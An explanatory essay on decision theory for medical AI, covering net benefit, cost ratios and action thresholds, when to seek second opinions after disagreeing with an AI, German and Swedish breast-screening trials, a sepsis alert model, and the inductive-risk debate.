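Researchers can also add up the two kinds of error over many patients, to judge whether a test is worth using. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure for this called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives per patient − (false positives per patient / cost ratio)

Among the patients the doctors treat, true positives have the condition and false positives don't. Vickers and colleagues compare the calculation to that of a wine importer who earns dollars, spends euros and needs an exchange rate to work out her profit. For the doctors, the exchange rate is the number of false positives worth one true positive.

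Their example is a test for aggressive prostate cancer in men with a raised PSA, a blood marker. Of every 100 such men, 10 have the cancer. The test finds 4 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. For a doctor who thinks missing a cancer is 9 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the 9 false positives cancel out one true positive, so the test has a net benefit of 4 − 1 = 3 cancers per 100 men. Biopsying all 100 would have a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0, so this doctor should use the test. A doctor who thinks missing a cancer is 49 times as bad should instead biopsy everyone, because that has a net benefit of 8.2, compared with 3.8 for the test.

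The table applies net benefit to the radiologist, using two groups of 1,000 patients. Patients in the first group have scans that look clear to her, and each has a 2% chance of a bleed. Each patient in the second group has a 60% chance. Net benefit is measured in bleeds caught per 1,000 patients.

| Policy | 2% group: total cost | 2% group: net benefit | 60% group: total cost | 60% group: net benefit |
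|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home | 400 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Do what the AI's verdict calls for | 138 | 13.1 | 1,240 | 538 |
| Keep everyone | 980 | −29 | 400 | 580 |

The best policy is to follow the AI in the first group and keep everyone in the second, which is also the result of applying the threshold to each patient. The two methods agree because a policy with a lower expected cost always has a higher net benefit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves this by showing that net benefit is expected cost on a different scale.

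In the first group, following the AI leads to 100 errors: 98 false alarms and 2 misses. That is five times as many errors as sending everyone home, but they do about a third as much harm. Anyone who judged the two policies by accuracy would choose the wrong one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to report a measure such as net benefit for any medical AI. They argue that good statistical performance alone cannot show that doctors should use a system.

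The average across 1,000 patients is the radiologist's best guide to what will happen to the one in front of her, as long as she doesn't know whether he is one of the 18 flagged patients who are bleeding or one of the 98 who are not. This is true even though a patient who isn't bleeding will stay overnight unnecessarily. She also doesn't need to be convinced that he is bleeding before she acts. Vickers and colleagues compare a person with two bus routes home, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. If he is in a hurry, he should take the first, even if he has recorded too few trips to establish that it is faster.

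### Who sets the costs?

The cost ratio is a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and reasonable people disagree about it. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps surgeons choose between an extensive operation and a conservative one. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, but when researchers consulted clinicians from different countries, the thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5 times as bad.

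Differences of that size can change the radiologist's decision. At a cost ratio of 2, the median in the chest X-ray experiment, her threshold would be 33%, and she should send both of her patients home.

Since the patient bears most of the harm from either error, he has a strong claim to set the ratio. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants doctors to find any lethal cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. Both can be reasonable, and their doctors should use different thresholds. American law gives patients some protection because, as *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* (1984) points out, informed consent requires a physician to disclose the risks of alternative treatments. But a radiologist may never meet the patient whose scan she reads, so a hospital might set a default ratio and let the treating doctor adjust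 it with the patient.

The professional's own costs can also affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same threshold for a judge deciding on bail, then add a personal cost that the judge bears only if he overrules the algorithm and is wrong. Suppose the radiologist would face an investigation if she missed a bleed the AI had flagged, and she dreads the investigation as much as the miss itself. The miss would then cost her 40, and her threshold after a flag would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. She would keep a patient with a 3% chance of a bleed, although he should go home if only the costs to him counted.

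Nobody can avoid setting a cost ratio, because every decision implies one. A doctor who sends home a patient with a 15.5% chance of a bleed is acting as though a miss were less than 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm, even if she has never thought about it. If one of the costs isn't stated, there is no threshold to apply. Yamin and colleagues tested such cases by replacing the cost of an unnecessary intervention with an irrelevant sentence about how long the intervention would take. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide.

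People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on the cost ratio. The radiologist should keep the patient with the flagged scan at any ratio above 5.4, and the one with the cleared scan at any ratio above 6. Three colleagues with ratios of 10, 20 and 40 would have thresholds of 9.1%, 4.8% and 2.4%, so all three would keep both patients. They would need to settle their differences only when the credence for a patient fell between their thresholds.

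### Harms that fall on different people

When a judge decides on bail, the two errors harm different people. Jailing a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble harms the defendant, while releasing one who then commits a crime harms somebody else. The threshold formula adds both costs together, as though a benefit to one person could make up for a harm to another. Doctors have less experience with this problem. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) observes that clinical applications of decision theory had mostly concerned choices by individuals, and it assigns prescriptive questions about groups to moral philosophy, political theory and welfare economics.

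If it is acceptable to add up harms to different people, the rule can include them. Suppose that the patient's bed would otherwise go to someone waiting in the emergency department, and that the delay harms that person as much as an unnecessary stay harms the patient. Keeping the patient causes this delay whether or not he is bleeding, so the cost of a false alarm rises from 1 to 2, and the cost of a miss falls from 20 to 19 because sending him home frees the bed. The threshold becomes 2/21, or 9.5%, and the radiologist should still keep both patients. She should send such patients home only if the harm to others is more than about twice the harm of an unnecessary stay.

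In other cases, it is a mistake to decide by adding up the harms. Many people think it wrong to jail someone for something he will probably not do, even if jailing him would lower the total harm. A supporter of the threshold rule can accept this by applying the rule only to actions that are already permissible. The law does something similar when it sets standards of proof in advance instead of letting each court weigh the harms afresh. The rule is easiest to defend when one person bears both risks and has agreed to the trade-off, as patients often have.

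### Costs that share no scale

Hospitals already accept some risk of missing a bleed to spare other patients an unnecessary night's stay. One might argue that no number of unnecessary nights could be as bad as one case of permanent brain damage, but then the cost ratio would be infinite and the threshold zero. The radiologist would have to keep every patient with any chance of a bleed, including those she and the AI both thought were fine, and no hospital does that.

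The rule requires only a judgement about trade-offs, which doctors can often make directly, without saying how bad an outcome such as brain damage is by itself. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer in men like her patient. That limit sets her threshold at 10% and her cost ratio at 9.

A more modest objection is that such judgements are too rough to give a single number. The radiologist might say only that a miss is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which would put her threshold somewhere between 2% and 16.7%. She should still send home a patient with a 1% chance of a bleed and keep one with a 30% chance. But the patients at 15.5% and 14.3% would fall inside the range, so the rule would not settle either case. She could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as what the patient prefers or whether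 someone at home could watch him overnight.

### False alarms that wear people out

Of the 116 flags in the first group, 98 are false. Staff who have dealt with dozens of false flags may stop looking closely at the next one. If the radiologist applies the threshold to one patient at a time, she leaves out this effect, because each false alarm tires her colleagues only slightly and the harm falls on some later patient.

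A hospital can account for the fatigue by adding it to the cost of each false alarm. In the first group, following the AI costs 262 less than sending everyone home. With 98 false alarms, the policy remains worthwhile unless fatigue adds more than about 2.7 to the cost of each one, which is nearly three times the cost of the unnecessary stay itself.

Vickers and colleagues describe another method, subtracting the burden of the test from its net benefit. The hospital asks how many scans it would run through a perfect AI to find one extra bleed. If the answer is 200, the burden is 1/200 of a bleed per patient, or 5 bleeds per 1,000 patients, and the net benefit of following the AI falls from 13.1 to 8.1.

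The damage also depends on how fatigue changes what staff do. If tired staff ignored a random half of the flags, the policy would lose half its net benefit but would still be better than sending everyone home. It would be worse than sending everyone home only if the false alarms also made staff careless with other patients, and led them to miss at least 7 more bleeds per 1,000 scans in the group. A radiologist can't notice this effect while reading one scan, so the hospital would have to look for it in its records.

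## When is a second opinion or another test better than choosing a side?

So far the radiologist has chosen between keeping the patient and sending him home. She could also get more evidence first, by asking a colleague to read the scan or ordering another one. This is worth doing if the new evidence might change her decision and the expected benefit outweighs the harm of the delay.

After the flag, her credence in a bleed is 15.5%, and keeping the patient has an expected cost of 0.845, taking the cost of a false alarm as 1. Suppose a colleague reads scans with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and his errors are independent of hers and the AI's. His verdict multiplies the odds of a bleed by 0.95/0.05 = 19 if he sees one and divides them by 19 if he doesn't. If he sees a bleed, her credence rises to 78% and she keeps the patient. If he sees none, it falls to just under 1%, well below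 her action threshold of 4.8%, and she sends the patient home.

He will miss 5% of bleeds, at a cost of 20 each, and raise a false alarm for 5% of the patients without one, at a cost of 1 each:

expected cost with a second reading = (0.155 × 0.05 × 20) + (0.845 × 0.05 × 1) = 0.197

The second reading therefore saves about 0.65 of a false alarm. This saving is called the value of information, and the second reading is worthwhile only if the delay and the use of her colleague's time don't outweigh it. For the scan that the AI cleared, where her credence is 14.3%, a second reading is worth about 0.67 of a false alarm.

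A second reading lowers the total cost mainly by letting more patients go home. Of 1,000 patients whose scans look clear to her, the AI flags 116. If she kept them all, 98 would stay unnecessarily. If her colleague read their scans, she would keep about 22 and send about 94 home, including one with a bleed. The total cost would fall from 98 to about 23.

### When no answer would change the action

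A second opinion is useless if the doctor would do the same thing whatever the answer. For the patient with an artificial heart valve, she needs to be about 95% sure of a bleed before acting on it, because acting on a false alarm would be worse than missing a bleed. After the AI's flag, she plans to send him home on his blood thinner. If her colleague saw a bleed, her credence would rise only to 78%, so she would still send him home.

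A second opinion can also be worthless because the colleague is too likely to make the same mistakes she does. She can send the original patient home only if a clearance divides the odds of a bleed by at least 3.7. Suppose her colleague catches only 70 in 100 of the bleeds that she overlooks and the AI flags, because faint bleeds are hard for any human to see. His clearance would then divide the odds by about 3.2 and leave her credence in a bleed at 5.5%, so she would keep the patient whatever he said. A repeat scan a few hours later might be more useful than another look at the same image, since its errors should overlap less with hers.

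For the same reason, her colleague should read the scan before he hears what she and the AI concluded. If he already knows, his answer may partly repeat theirs.

### One threshold for testing and another for treating

A doctor who can order a test has three options, so Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper gives her two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, she should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and do what the result indicates. In the terms used here:

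testing threshold = (false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + cost of the test) / (false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + sensitivity × cost of a miss)

test-treatment threshold = (specificity × cost of a false alarm − cost of the test) / (specificity × cost of a false alarm + miss rate × cost of a miss)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, and the miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. The table gives both thresholds for the colleague's reading.

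| Cost of the second reading (a false alarm = 1) | Send home without asking, below | Keep without asking, above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26% | 48.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.79% | 43.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 17.9% |

As the cost of a second reading rises, the range in which she should ask for one shrinks toward the action threshold of 4.8%, and it disappears when the reading costs about 0.86. A second reading is most valuable at the threshold, where keeping the patient and sending him home have the same expected cost.

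Even a free second reading is useless when a radiologist's credence that the patient is bleeding is below 0.26% or above 48.7%. So she can be very unsure and still have no use for another opinion. At a credence of 50%, where she is most unsure, she should simply keep the patient.

### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" for doctors who use an AI as a second opinion. A doctor can go ahead if the AI confirms her diagnosis, but must ask another physician if the AI contradicts it.

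The radiologist's numbers support it. The table shows what her colleague's reading would be worth after each combination of her impression and the AI's verdict.

| Her credence before the verdict | AI's verdict | Her credence after it | Value of a second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No bleed | 0.23% | 0 |
| 2% | Bleed | 15.5% | 0.65 |
| 60% | No bleed | 14.3% | 0.67 |
| 60% | Bleed | 93% | 0 |

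When she and the AI agree, nothing her colleague could say would change what she should do. When she and the AI disagree, his opinion is worth well over half as much as avoiding a false alarm. So the AI's verdict helps her decide which scans to take to a colleague.

Kempt and Nagel's argument is about responsibility. When two physicians disagree, they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. An AI can't give reasons of this kind or respond to the doctor's. They argue that techniques for interpreting an AI's output don't solve this problem, because the doctor has to supply the interpretation herself. So she has to justify her decision against a verdict she can't check or argue with. Bringing in another physician restores the exchange of reasons and keeps responsibility with people.

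They compare the AI to a trusted colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before he can explain it. They think the physician in charge may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer share responsibility for it.

This seems right about adopting the diagnosis but not about acting on it. If the dead colleague had reported a bleed, it would be reckless to send the patient home just because nobody could ask him why, since his report is still evidence. Kempt and Nagel accept an AI's agreement as confirming evidence, so its disagreement must count as evidence too. If no other radiologist is on duty, she should keep the patient overnight because of the flag.

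Letting a second physician break the tie, as in Kempt and Nagel's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), ignores the costs of the two errors. Suppose the colleague who catches only 70 in 100 of the bleeds the first physician overlooks agrees with her that the scan is clear. The humans outvote the AI by two to one, yet the chance of a bleed is still 5.5% and she should keep the patient.

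Kempt and Nagel also worry that doctors will look at the AI's diagnosis first and then fit their own to it. The rule would then rarely apply, because doctors and the AI would seldom disagree. One solution they suggest is an AI that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

### Whether agreement needs checking too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor and an AI may reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. If the doctor can't tell why an opaque AI disagrees with her, she also can't tell why it agrees. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to require another physician in both cases. The AI would then save no time and might slow diagnosis, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

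They are right that agreement can be wrong, but it may be wrong too rarely to make a second opinion worthwhile. When the radiologist and the AI both think the scan is clear, the chance of a bleed is 0.23%. If her colleague then reported a bleed, the chance would rise to 4.1%, still below the action threshold.

However, this result depends on the AI's errors being independent of hers. Suppose again that it catches only 45 of every 100 bleeds she overlooks. Its agreement is then much less reassuring, leaving a 1.2% chance of a bleed. A second reading would be worth about 0.18 of a false alarm, compared with 0.79 after a flag from the same AI. If the burden of a colleague's reading equalled 0.1 of a false alarm, she should ask for one even when the AI agrees with her.

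If the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, it flags 116 of the 1,000 patients whose scans look clear to her. The rule of disagreement requires a second reading for only those 116, while Jongsma and Sand's version requires one for all 1,000. A hospital could instead have colleagues reread a random sample of the scans on which radiologists and the AI agree. This would show how often both miss the same bleed, and so whether it is safe to leave the rest unchecked.

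### Disagreements that another reader cannot settle

Jongsma and Sand returned to the subject with Giorgia Pozzi in 2026 and rejected the idea of one standard protocol for all disagreements. They criticise three approaches, including deferring to the AI and overruling it. Deference, they argue, relies on inflated claims about AI accuracy and overlooks what a doctor learns from talking to the patient. They find that many laws and guidelines let humans overrule an AI but rarely explain when they should. They give the example of a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system.

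One objection to seeking a second opinion is that it delays treatment. In a fictional case of a patient with a lung clot, treatment has to be prompt, and waiting for another physician could harm the patient. The second physician might also recommend a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving three opinions to reconcile instead of two. The second physician may also have the same biases as the first.

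The expected harm from delay can be subtracted from the value of information. Suppose that waiting for a second reading would make any bleed worse, adding a harm of 4 for a patient who has one. At a credence of 15.5%, the expected harm from waiting would be 0.155 × 4 = 0.62, almost as much as the reading is worth. In the radiologist's case, waiting should do much less harm, because the patient stays under observation while a colleague looks at the scan.

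Another reader is little help when the disagreement isn't about the scan. In the lung-clot case, nobody doubts the clot, so a second reading of the scan wouldn't help, however accurate the reader. The doctor would do better to ask a specialist how likely this patient is to bleed on the drug, or to ask the patient how he weighs the risks.

Pozzi and colleagues also point out that doctors can often choose something between the two recommendations, such as a short course of anticoagulants in their example. They see disagreement as a useful sign of uncertainty, which might prompt a doctor to repeat a test or reconsider the dose. But a compromise is not always safer. Half a dose could leave a patient at risk of both clotting and bleeding, so a doctor would need to compare its expected harm with that of the other options.

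Their case against a single protocol for every disagreement is persuasive. It is weaker against a protocol for one yes-or-no question that a hospital faces thousands of times, because the hospital can estimate the error rates and agree on how serious each kind of error is in advance.

### Whether the direction of the disagreement matters

Kempt and Nagel's rule is the same whether the AI reports a disease the doctor doubts or rules out one she suspects. A second reading is worth about the same in both of the radiologist's cases, but not when she is surer of herself.

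Suppose she is 99% sure that a patient is bleeding and the AI clears the scan. Her credence falls to 92%, and no answer from her colleague could bring it below the action threshold, so she should keep the patient without asking him. Now suppose she is 99% sure that a scan is clear and the AI flags it. Her credence in a bleed rises from 1% to 8.3%, and her colleague's reading would be worth 0.79, so she should ask him before she sends the patient home.

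When a miss is the worse error, a confident doctor can act on her own suspicion even if the AI clears the patient, but she should be slower to dismiss the AI's flag. For the heart-valve patient, a false alarm is worse, so the advice reverses. A rule for handling disagreement should depend on whether the doctor or the AI suspects a problem, and on which error is worse for the patient.

### How breast screening handles disagreement in Germany

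The largest studies of what happens when human readers and an AI disagree come from breast-cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. If they find something suspicious, they may recall the woman for further examination.

The German study PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe rules that differ with the direction of the disagreement:

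- If a radiologist reads a mammogram as clear and the AI rates it highly suspicious, the software alerts her and marks the suspicious area. She looks again, and can accept or reject the suggestion.
- If either radiologist finds a mammogram suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference with both readers and a head radiologist, even if the AI has tagged it as normal.

When the AI flags a mammogram, the same reader looks at it again, while a human reader's suspicion brings in a third reader. The second look takes little time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for mammograms the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 16 seconds for those it tagged as normal.

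A second look found cancer far more often when the AI had raised an alert than when it had tagged the mammogram as normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about mammograms they had read as clear, and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Consensus conferences reviewed 8,032 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for about every 400 conferences.

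Recalls after an alert produced fewer than 2 false alarms per cancer found, so they were worthwhile under almost any plausible view of how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. Recalls that went against a "normal" tag produced about 94 false alarms per cancer found, so on average they were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad, before counting the time spent in conferences. Some people would accept that ratio, since only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy.

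The comparison depends partly on how the manufacturer set up the AI, which rated about 1.5% of mammograms highly suspicious and tagged 57% as normal. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI's normal tag had been final and nobody had read those mammograms. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, and the detection rate still 16.7% higher.

Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, so the finding that recalls did not rise depends on the adjustment.

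Nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to see how many developed cancer. Until those results appear, we can't tell whether the programme should have sent rejected alerts to a second radiologist, as the rule of disagreement would require.

### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids the problem of self-selection because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

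Two radiologists read each case with a high AI score, without waiting for anyone to disagree with the score. Only one radiologist read a case with a low score, but that radiologist could still recall the patient. Radiologists could also refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

For roughly the top 1% of scores, the trial came close to requiring radiologists to act on the AI's verdict. They were told to recall these women unless the AI's finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women, setting aside the AI's strongest warnings about 400 times. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need the final say to keep false alarms down. It also shows that an exception for obvious errors can leave a lot of room for human judgement.

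| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI detected 76 more cancers with only 7 more false positives and 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not enough to show a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. This met the trial's test that AI screening was not substantially worse, but the difference could be due to chance.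 Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

These results are strong evidence for the Swedish procedure as a whole, but weaker evidence for any rule about disagreement, because the AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Radiologists saw risk scores and marks on the images, and the AI determined how many of them read each mammogram. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement. The trial also took place in a programme with a low recall rate, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading mammograms. Less experienced readers might be worse at telling which flags to reject.

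Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the rule of disagreement. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent it to a consensus conference even if neither had found anything. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. But the study compared combinations of readers, not ways of settling their disagreements. To test the rule, researchers would have to take mammograms on which a radiologist and the AI disagree, randomly send half to a second radiologist, let the first radiologist's judgement stand for the rest, and follow both groups of women for years.

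## Does the AI's verdict already contain a judgement about costs?

Most AI systems that answer yes-or-no questions compute a score and compare it with a cut-off. An AI that checks scans for bleeds flags a scan if the score is above the cut-off and clears it if not. Lowering the cut-off catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it is deciding how many extra false alarms to accept to catch one more bleed. That decision is a judgement about costs, and a user who sees only "bleed" or "no bleed" can't tell what it was.

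Suppose the score is a probability, and the AI gives a patient an 8% chance of a bleed. If the cut-off is 50%, the verdict is "no bleed". A treating doctor who can't read scans, and who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, should keep any patient whose chance of a bleed is above 4.8%. She should therefore keep this one despite the verdict. She accepts the AI's 8% but disagrees with whoever chose the 50% cut-off, which suits only people who think the two errors are equally bad.

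The radiologist shouldn't simply adopt the 8%, because she has also read the scan. If 4% of the hospital's head scans show a bleed, a score of 8% roughly doubles the odds of a bleed for an average patient. Raising her own odds of 1 to 49 by the same factor would bring her credence to about 4.1%, and she should send the patient home. If 10% of the hospital's scans show a bleed, a score of 8% is slight evidence against one.

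### What a different cut-off does to the evidence

The radiologist's AI has had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 so far. The table shows what could happen if the hospital moved the AI's cut-off. Before the AI gives its verdict, her credence in a bleed is 2% for the scan it flags and 60% for the one it clears.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity, specificity | A flag multiplies the odds by | A clearance divides the odds by | After a flag, from 2% | After a clearance, from 60% |
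|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.99, 0.60 | 2.5 | 60 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Middle | 0.90, 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| High | 0.60, 0.99 | 60 | 2.5 | 55% | 38% |

With the low cut-off, the AI flags 40% of the scans that have no bleed, so a flag is weak evidence. After a flag, the first patient's chance of a bleed is about equal to her action threshold, so keeping him has almost the same expected cost as sending him home. A clearance is strong evidence, because the AI misses only 1 bleed in 100. It lowers the second patient's chance of a bleed to 2.4%, so she should send him home, whereas with the middle cut-off she should keep him.

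If nobody tells her that the hospital has lowered the cut-off to avoid misses, she may allow for the cost of a miss a second time. Suppose she gives a patient a 1% chance of a bleed and the AI flags him. If she still multiplies the odds by 9, she will get 8.3% and keep him. But a flag is weaker evidence at the lower cut-off, so the right figure is 2.4% and he should go home.

She would do better to see the score. Of 1,000 patients whose scans look clear to her, the AI with the low cut-off flags about 412, and the flag alone gives each of them a 4.8% chance of a bleed. Their scores would separate them:

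| Score | Patients | Patients with a bleed | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high cut-off | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Between the middle and high cut-offs | 94 | 6 | 6.4% |
| Between the low and middle cut-offs | 296 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Below the low cut-off | 588 | 0.2 | 0.03% |

She should keep the 116 patients in the top two rows and send the rest home. The low cut-off flags the 296 in the third row even though their scores are evidence against a bleed.

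No single cut-off suits both of her cases. When she already suspects a bleed, a patient who scores between the low and middle cut-offs still has a 31% chance of having one, so she should send home only patients who score below the low cut-off. If a manufacturer has to pick one cut-off for every user and every patient, it will be wrong for many of them.

### What a user should ask for

The score is the most useful thing to ask for, along with evidence that it is calibrated. If it is, about 8% of the patients to whom the AI gives an 8% chance of a bleed will have one. Without that evidence, a user can't compare the score with an action threshold.

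If the software shows only a verdict, the user needs its sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the hospital uses. Manufacturers and researchers often report the AUC instead. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. It covers all cut-offs, so it is the same for all three rows of the first table. The review *Transforming sepsis management* points out that hospitals also need error rates at the alert threshold they will use.

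### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of this model (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

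The score is not a probability, and each health system chooses the cut-off at which staff receive an alert. The most recent independent evaluation is a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while the model ran silently, so its alerts could not have influenced treatment. They used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

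The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without, counting each stay once. An alert therefore multiplied the odds of sepsis by 5. Since only 3.3% of all stays involved sepsis, 14.5% of flagged stays did, or one true alert for every 6 false ones.

That count overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the 8 hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. But a doctor who receives an alert wants to know whether this patient will develop sepsis soon. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by what happened in the next 8 hours, only about 4% of alerts were right, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

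On the first count, responding to an average alert is worthwhile if ignoring a true one is at least 6 times as bad as responding to a false one. On the second, it has to be at least 24 times as bad. A nurse's quick check might be worthwhile on either count, while a course of antibiotics might be worthwhile only on the first. A hospital therefore can't choose a sensible cut-off without deciding what staff should do when an alert arrives.

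Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for 8 hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been useful. So when no alert appears, the reason may be the muting rule rather than a low score.

The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in Cleveland. Specificity at those cut-offs was 83% and 96%, so an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.5 in Michigan and 15 in Cleveland. A doctor who moved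 between the two would have to relearn how much to trust an alert.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should require stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

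On Rudner's view, a verdict of "no bleed" contains a value judgement even if the programmer left the cut-off at 50% only because it was the software's default.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He also pointed out that people may use one hypothesis in many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could be right for all of them. The radiologist's two patients are an example, because each needs a different cut-off.

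Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% must first accept the hypothesis that the probability is 8%, which already requires a value judgement. Jeffrey could answer that having a credence of 8% is not the same as accepting a claim about that credence. This seems right about the radiologist's own credences. But a hospital that relies on an AI's probabilities accepts the claim that the AI is calibrated for its patients. It has to decide how many scans to check before relying on that claim, and it should check more if errors would be worse.

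Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and extended it to earlier stages of research. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide a tumour will overstate the danger of dioxin, while one who calls none of them tumours will understate it. Douglas thinks values help determine how much evidence is enough, but she does not count them as evidence for a claim.

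Medical AI has the same problem, because it learns from scans that people have labelled. If the radiologists labelled every doubtful bright spot as a bleed, the AI's 8% is the probability that a cautious radiologist would call the scan a bleed. A user who then applied a low action threshold would count the cost of a miss twice, even though the AI reported a probability.

Jeffrey's proposal still leaves the largest and most avoidable value judgement, the final cut-off, to people who know the patient. It doesn't remove value judgements from the labels or ensure that people will use the probabilities well. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities, but on average their own estimates became no more accurate.

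### When the stakes change the stated probability

Jeffrey's division of labour also requires the reported probability to stay the same when the costs change. An image-reading AI that receives only the scan meets this condition automatically. A language model may not, because users can describe the costs in the same message as the evidence.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, six small models changed their probabilities once costs were attached. The study used 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, in fields such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. For each case, Yamin and colleagues asked a model five times for a probability alone and averaged its answers. Then, in a new conversation, they added a choice of actions and their costs, and asked for both a probability and an action.

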